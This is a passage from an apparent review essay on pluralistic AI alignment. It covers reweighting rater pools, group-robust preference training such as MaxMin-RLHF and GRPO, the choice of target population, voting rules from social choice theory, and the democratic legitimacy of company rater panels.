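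The researchers suggest that the hard panel beat the US sample because the lottery protects members of scarce groups. That can't explain why the hard panel also beat the soft panel, whose weights come from the same lottery. A better test would draw several panels with quotas and several without, and train on each for the same number of updates. If the panels without quotas did just as well, repetition would be the likely cause.

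Comparing the soft panel with the full pool is fairer, because both models saw the same pairs the same number of times. The soft panel's advantage was only two points above an even split. Demographics may not explain all of it, because the full pool counted every comparison equally, which gave prolific raters more influence, whereas the soft panel gave them no extra influence.

### Training for the group served worst

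Reweighting can still leave a small group badly served, since the group may also be small in the target population. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that a small Llama model trained on PRISM or Community Alignment tended to separate preferred from rejected replies less clearly for education groups with few raters. This problem was not visible in the overall average because those groups contributed few comparisons.

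Two methods from 2024 instead train for whichever group is doing worst. MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gives each group its own reward model and chooses the assistant that maximizes:

lowest average reward for any group − penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to, so the method can infer the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person. During preference optimization, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that group's reward.

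Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that training on a single reward model leaves a gap between how well the trained model serves a group and how well it could serve that group. Their lower bound on this gap rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the pool shrinks.

To test the method, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes. GPT-4 also judged the trained assistants against the starting model, Tulu 2 7B:

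| Training | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Reward model's accuracy, minority | Assistant's win rate, majority | Assistant's win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equal | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

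The single reward model did worse than chance for the minority as soon as the split reached 2 to 1. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row. By that comparison, the second group gained eight points, and in the paper's two other pairs of groups it gained two and three. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so these gains could be due to chance.

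Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO, without separate reward models. Their method (unrelated to the better-known algorithm also called GRPO) minimizes the largest loss of any group. After each comparison, it multiplies the weight of the rater's group by e^(step size × loss), with an adjustment for the group's size, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Groups whose preferences the model predicts badly therefore gain influence during training.

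The method also adds the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. A developer who uses it this way has to know each user's group, because the model was trained with the group in the prompt.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most common answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. Compared with ordinary training, robust training improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

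The two countries that gained weight appear to be Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most questions of the five (712), and Egypt had nearly as many as Nigeria (570 and 572), so giving extra weight to countries with less data would have missed the problem.

The researchers acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance, and that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn. A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, which no model can fix. In the two-group example, even the best possible predictions leave an average loss of 0.50 for group A and 0.61 for group B, so the method would still give group B extra weight.

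### The choice of zero can decide the answer

MaxMin-RLHF must identify the group with the lowest reward, but comparisons show only the gap between two answers' rewards, not how high either reward is. In the two-group example, the gap between X and Y is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = +1.39 for group A and ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85 for group B.

Suppose the assistant chooses between X and Y with no penalty for leaving the starting model. If both groups' rewards are zero at Y, the max-min rule picks Y. If they are zero at X, it picks X:

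| Zero point | Answer | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | +1.39 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Y | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 (chosen) |
| X | X | 0 | 0 | 0 (chosen) |
| X | Y | −1.39 | +0.85 | −1.39 |

Training favors whichever answer is set to zero, because moving away from it makes one group worse off. The penalty weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the assistant starts out giving X and Y equally often and β is 1, it ends up giving X 30% of the time under the first choice of zero, the same result as training on group B alone, and 80% under the second, the same result as training on group A alone.

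MaxMin-RLHF's objective compares the separate reward models' scores directly, so its result depends on where training happens to set each model's zero point. Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids this problem because its loss uses only the difference between two rewards. In the example, if the prompts didn't mention groups, training would leave no gap between the rewards for X and Y, since favoring X would raise group B's loss and favoring Y would raise group A's. If the prompts identify the groups, the model can learn the two preferences separately.

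Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, set the zero point of the reward scale by assumption. They treat each group's reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, plus a constant shared by all groups. The constant does not affect any comparison between answers, but they warn that changing it can change which model their method considers best, for example when they multiply the groups' rewards together instead of taking the lowest.

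Their second method doesn't need rewards, only how often each answer beats the others. If it weighted the two groups equally in the example, it would always choose X, which wins 55% of comparisons. The method solves the zero-point problem but gives up the special protection for the worst-off group.

Another option is to measure each group's regret, which is how far its reward falls below the best it could get. *A-IPO* (2025) describes a method called MinMax-DPO that minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is zero when the assistant always gives its favorite answer. Without a penalty, the assistant in the example would give X 62% of the time, and each group would have a regret of 0.53. The method still assumes that a point of reward means the same to both groups.

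### Methods since 2024

Training directly on the lowest reward isn't always the best way to help the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) used survey questions from different countries to compare it with adaptive weights, which change gradually as groups do better or worse. With adaptive weights, the worst-off group's score was about 0.81 to 0.84 on one task, up from 0.66 to 0.72 before tuning. Training on the lowest reward consistently gave that group a lower score than adaptive weights did. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also found adaptive weights the fairest, but it tested only multiple-choice questions on one small model, so the result may not carry over to conversation.

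Other methods try to fix particular weaknesses. MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, according to *MPO* (2025), which instead combines models already trained for different preferences. *TPO* (2026) notes that group-robust methods protect against changes in the mix of groups but treat each group's preferences as fixed, and it adds protection against changes within groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each answer against a baseline of the rewards typical of its own group.

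*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) tries to make a model's answers proportional to the sizes of the groups in the pool, rather than to protect the worst-off group. It shows that comparisons alone can narrow down how large those groups might be, even if nobody recorded the groups. This doesn't correct an unrepresentative pool, because the answers would match the proportions of groups among the raters, not among the public.

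A developer can also give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method called GLHF for groups that overlap, such as women and people over 60. It keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for every group they belong to. With enough data, no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular with any group than what GLHF gives its members. In the two-group example, GLHF could give X to group A and Y to group B. GLHF needs only comparisons to learn, so the choice of zero doesn't matter.

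Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person. They measured how much better off each group would be with the best single mix of coffees for that group. On average, the worst-served group would have been 8% better off than under GLHF, 12% better off than under random serving, and 28% better off than under a method that served everyone the same mix. Random serving therefore did nearly as well as GLHF. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, which may have made GLHF look better than it would on groups chosen in advance.

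Training a separate model for each group doesn't guarantee equal results either. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) did this with the same amount of data for each group. Each model matched its group's answers better than before, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew.

### What no weighting can repair

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the pool, because the group's weight would be its share of the population divided by its share of the pool, which is zero. None of the people who answered Anthropic's red-team survey was under 25, so if they were typical of the red team, no weight could add the judgments of people under 25. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can predict an absent group's preferences from those of similar people, but the prediction could be wrong. Group-robust training doesn't protect absent groups, because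 it can't measure a loss for people who made no comparisons.

Developers also can't weight by traits that nobody recorded, or by traits they can't link to the ratings, as with InstructGPT's anonymous survey. MaxMin-RLHF can sometimes infer unrecorded groups, but pairwise choices don't always contain enough information to identify them, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Weighting by recorded traits can even make the pool less representative on an unrecorded one. If the few older people who join a pool are unusually secular, giving them more weight makes the whole pool more secular.

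Finally, the people who join may differ from other members of their group. Si's slides show that each cell then adds an error equal to its population share, times the fraction of its members who didn't take part, times the difference between participants and nonparticipants. Recruiting more raters of the same kind won't reduce that difference.

Suppose that in the two-group example, group B's raters prefer X 30% of the time, but the rest of group B, which is nearly all of it, prefers X only 10% of the time. A public split evenly between the two groups would then prefer X about 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of the time. The weighted pool would still give 55%, so the reward model would score X above Y even though most of the public prefers Y.

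Methods that train a separate model for each community and combine them by population share have the same weakness. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that the approach assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. A developer could check this assumption by surveying a random sample of the community, including people who would never sign up as raters.

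## Which population should a rater pool represent?

Reweighting requires a target population, and the formulas work equally well whether the target is American adults, a chatbot's users or everyone alive. The choice depends partly on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, not all of which require a representative pool.

### Three roles for raters

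In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers. In the evidence role, they tell the designers something new, either about facts (such as whether a drug dosage is correct) or about a community's views (such as whether people there would find a joke offensive). In the authority role, raters' decisions count because of whom they represent, even if the designers think those decisions are mistaken.

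| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy? | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Mostly as error, so a majority label is often enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the result, so keep the percentages |
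| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this answer? | As normal, to be settled by a fair rule |

Only the last two roles require a representative pool. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, so it wasn't a failure that they didn't resemble the public. When raters judge facts about harm, Coyne argues that including a wide range of people matters more than matching the population's proportions, because people in an affected group may notice a danger that others miss.

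If raters have the authority to decide on the public's behalf, the company must also accept decisions it dislikes. A company that recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes people who disagree with its staff is again using raters to extend its staff's judgment. If it still advertises the result as the public's choice, it may appear less responsible for harmful answers than it is.

Coyne recommends separate pools for separate questions. Designers can settle matters of style, since the company's reputation is at stake, while people with relevant knowledge check facts. A pool that represents the public should decide how a model handles political controversy, such as whether it answers when someone asks who won the 2020 US election. The public would not decide who won. Coyne leaves open how to combine the pools' judgments when, for example, an answer is accurate but offensive.

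### Six candidate populations

**A product's users** are the natural choice for judging whether an answer is helpful, because they chose the product, read its answers and are easy for the developer to reach. But Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, suspect that ChatGPT's users are younger and better educated than society as a whole, and that the users who give feedback are a self-selected group among them. Relying on current users can also keep underrepresented groups out of the pool. If a chatbot's answers put religious people off, few of them will be among the raters who could change those answers.

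A model also affects people who don't use it. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers, who may prefer to travel fast even though this creates more pollution for everyone else. Similarly, when a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter threatening eviction, the tenant has no say in what counts as a good reply.

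The population could be **everyone the system affects**, which would include the tenant. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from this group, which it calls the stakeholder population. This fits the widely shared idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But a popular chatbot affects nearly everyone a little and some people a great deal. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. That would mean giving some people's votes more weight than others', and somebody would have to measure how strong each person's claim is.

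**Citizens of one country** share laws and institutions that let them hold a company to account. A model that follows principles its own society endorses also avoids imposing foreign values on people. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, acknowledges the appeal of this but gives three reasons to look beyond national principles: some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies can still clash, and AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet.

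**Humanity** is the only human target that gives people a say regardless of their nationality or whether they can afford a subscription. It is also the hardest to sample. Barman, Lohse and de Regt think a truly representative world panel is hardly feasible because it would require detailed knowledge of every region's population. A panel of 1,000 would include only about seven Kenyans, far too few to represent the range of opinion in Kenya.

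**Experts** are the obvious choice for questions about medicine or law. On moral questions, they have studied the arguments and may notice inconsistencies that others miss. However, they disagree with each other, and their biases could put some groups at a disadvantage. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) examines whether the public might do better.

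One argument for drawing raters from the public is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority of 101 is right 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could benefit from the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and people disagree about whether ethical questions do.

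**Groups most exposed to harm** may recognize it when others don't. If most raters overlook antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority vote learns that such tropes are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests choosing the people a potential harm would affect most directly. This fits the finding that raters react more strongly to material about their own group. But the developer has to decide which groups qualify, and members of the same group won't all agree. Black raters, for example, were divided over the lynching-tree reply in DICES. Giving exposed groups the final say could also restrict what everyone else can ask about.

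The best argument for each population applies to only some of a model's behavior. Users are well placed to judge whether a response is helpful, and groups exposed to harm are well placed to identify it, but neither has an obvious right to set the rules on political subjects for everyone else.

### How the target changes the American share

The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, so a pool of 1,000 raters that matched the world's population would include about 41 Americans.

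The American share of a user base depends on the product. If a chatbot has a billion users, Americans can't make up more than 34% of them, even if every American uses it. If 150 million Americans use it, they make up 15% of users and would get 150 places in a proportional pool of 1,000 raters.

Now suppose Americans prefer answer X to answer Y 70% of the time and everyone else prefers it 48% of the time:

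| Target population | Americans per 1,000 raters | Pool prefers X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 41 | 48.9% | Y |
| Users of the example chatbot | 150 | 51.3% | X |
| Americans only | 1,000 | 70% | X |

The winner changes once Americans exceed 9% of the pool. Nobody's opinion differs between the rows, and each pool represents its target correctly.

About a third of OpenAI's 2025 panel of roughly 1,000 people lived in the United States. Each US resident's judgments would need a weight of about 0.12 for the panel to match the world's population, or 0.45 for it to match the example chatbot's users.

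### Choosing fairly when people disagree

Gabriel argues that even if we found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still reject it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel says the aim should instead be to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and considers three ways to do this.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the leading candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended them. Rights against violence have wide support but offer little guidance on most of what a chatbot does. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more, but fewer people accept them. A panel looking for such principles needs members from every major tradition, but they needn't be in proportion to each tradition's size, because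 a serious objection from one tradition is enough to show that a principle isn't shared.

The second approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and might prioritize the worst-off. Real raters can't forget who they are, so this approach is more useful for writing guidelines than for collecting preferences.

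The third approach is to combine people's actual views, through voting or some other method. Social choice theory studies this approach, which is the one most like training on a rater pool. Conitzer and colleagues note that instead of being sampled at random, stakeholders could elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it again.

Even perfect representatives wouldn't settle the outcome, because the voting rule matters too. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

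| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under a different reasonable voting rule. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated first because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest result (A over B) and B wins.

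Seth Baum divides the problem into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Measurement can matter as much as the other two. An environmentalist may drive fast but believe people should drive slowly to save energy. A car that learns from this person's driving will speed, while one that learns from their answers to a questionnaire won't. Similarly, a rater might choose a flattering reply but vote for a rule against flattery.

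Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the public or to the AI, because somebody must first decide whom to ask and how. When American women first gained the vote, for example, men voted on the question. Consulting the public reduces the designers' influence but can't eliminate it. This weakens the claim that a developer can stay neutral, but it doesn't justify consulting nobody, because a developer that picks the values alone counts only its own views.

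### Are preferences the right thing to collect?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the goal of training. Users who say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, for example, may be right about what they would enjoy without having considered whether it would be fair to the writers. The researchers argue that a rater who judges whether an answer is harmless is applying a standard rather than expressing a wish. The researchers want developers to aim for the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting users' values without manipulating them, and respecting other people too.

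Preferences also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a preference dataset is a snapshot, and that a model trained on it doesn't update as its users and the world change. A pool that represented the public perfectly in 2022 might not represent it now.

The usual alternative is a short list of standards, such as asking a model to be "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel (2025) argues in *A Matter of Principle?* that this gives too little guidance when a decision affects several parties. Someone still has to specify what those words require. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is. Their objection is a good reason to ask people about standards as well as individual answers, but the developer still has to choose which people to ask.

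### Can a company's panel make its rules legitimate?

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail on questions where reasonable people disagree. In their view, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is right, or enough political legitimacy to justify the answer without such a reason.

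Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses choosing values with putting them into a model. RLHF and Constitutional AI are techniques for the second task, and a developer can use them with values that experts or the public chose. Whether the choice was democratic depends on the procedure used to make it. This is a good defense of the techniques, but it doesn't show that any existing panel was democratic.

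The companies that build the models have also chosen the questions, recruited the participants and decided what to do with the results. Chalkidis considers a technocratic approach inevitable under this arrangement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. OpenAI's panel did poorly by this standard, since the company had the final say. Matching a panel to the census wouldn't fix this. Sana and colleagues, who developed the lottery method for weighting raters, warn that demographic representativeness is only part of democratic legitimacy.

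Coyne replies on the companies' behalf that a company could create a panel and let it make decisions, as governments do with independent agencies. The company would have to commit to the results before seeing them. There is little sign that developers have done this. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

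Another option is to rely on institutions that already have a public mandate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using law as a source of values, because lawmaking in a democracy is at least meant to be open and accountable. However, the law leaves most of a chatbot's choices open, such as how to console someone. It also does little to help users whose governments aren't democratic.

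How much legitimacy a developer needs may depend on how easily people can avoid its model. Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for public control is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion, but that argument holds only if a model's values can coerce its users. Someone who dislikes one chatbot and can easily switch to another is hardly coerced. The argument is much stronger when one company dominates the market, or when people have to use a particular model to apply for a government benefit.

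### When the majority would deny others' rights

If most people in a country oppose equal rights for a minority, a representative pool will tend to prefer answers that oppose those rights too, and better sampling will make the problem worse. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) distinguishes whether a procedure is legitimate from whether the norms it produces are good, since majorities have often supported discrimination.

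One response is to limit what the majority can decide. Barman, Lohse and de Regt propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point, because many countries already accept it, at least formally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider letting a minority veto some outcomes, or even following whoever objects most strongly. But someone must interpret the rights or decide who gets a veto, and a developer could use that power to suppress ordinary views it dislikes.

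A developer could also exclude raters with extreme views, but Barman, Lohse and de Regt ask who would define the range of reasonable opinion. Restricting the answers instead of the people would be less drastic. A rater who opposes equal rights for women could then still help judge recipes, travel advice and replies about grief, and the developer could publish the restrictions for others to challenge.

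### When countries' laws conflict

Some legal differences are easy to handle. For example, a model can warn travelers about Singapore's ban on importing e-cigarettes without applying the ban to users elsewhere. Laws that require a model to leave out a fact or state a falsehood are harder to handle, because users in other countries would rightly complain.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations* distinguishes laws that require a model to omit something from laws that require it to say something false. In the first case, the model can interpret the law narrowly, decline to answer where necessary and disclose that it is holding something back. In the second, the developer can't satisfy both the law and the paper's minimum standards. Local raters may not be able to settle the matter, because people who risk punishment for an honest opinion may not give one.

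### People who can't be sampled

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and developers seldom recruit children as raters. Leaving them out can change the result. Baum notes, for example, that young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. Animals can't take part at all, and neither can future generations, though today's decisions may affect them.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent those who can't state their preferences. A parent can speak for a small child's safety, but a parent and a 14-year-old may want very different answers to a question about sex. Nobody can check whether a representative of people who don't exist yet is right. Future people could also vastly outnumber those alive now, so giving their representatives a proportional vote would let a few people's guesses override everyone else's stated views. A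 developer could instead ask these representatives to identify harms, which is Coyne's evidence role and doesn't require a vote.

### Would one model per community avoid the question?

A developer could give each community its own model. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up so everyone can eat where they like. The developer could define the communities in advance, for example by country, or collect preferences first and group people whose preferences are similar.

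The result still depends on the boundaries. Suppose 50 people prefer answer X, 40 prefer answer Y, and each community's model gives the answer that most of its members prefer:

| Communities | Supporters of X and Y in each | Answers given | People who get the answer they didn't want |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 and 40 | X | 40 |
| Three, all mixed | 17 and 13, 17 and 13, 16 and 14 | X, X, X | 40 |
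| Three, divided differently | 30 and 0, 10 and 20, 10 and 20 | X, Y, Y | 20 |
| Two, grouped by opinion | 50 and 0, 0 and 40 | X, Y | 0 |

In the second row, splitting people up achieves nothing. In the third, two of the three models give Y, although most people prefer X. Politicians exploit the same effect when they redraw electoral districts. Grouping people by opinion works perfectly, but only for this question. People who agree about religion may disagree about immigration, so the developer would need new groups for each subject.

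Separate models also can't help when one decision applies to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a system that the US government uses for all its citizens. They also warn that models built for different groups may come into conflict with each other.

Taken to its limit, this approach gives every user a personal model, which removes the boundaries altogether. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that personalization could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personal models also bring back the problem with choosing users as the target population, because a tenant still has no say in a model that is fitted to the landlord.
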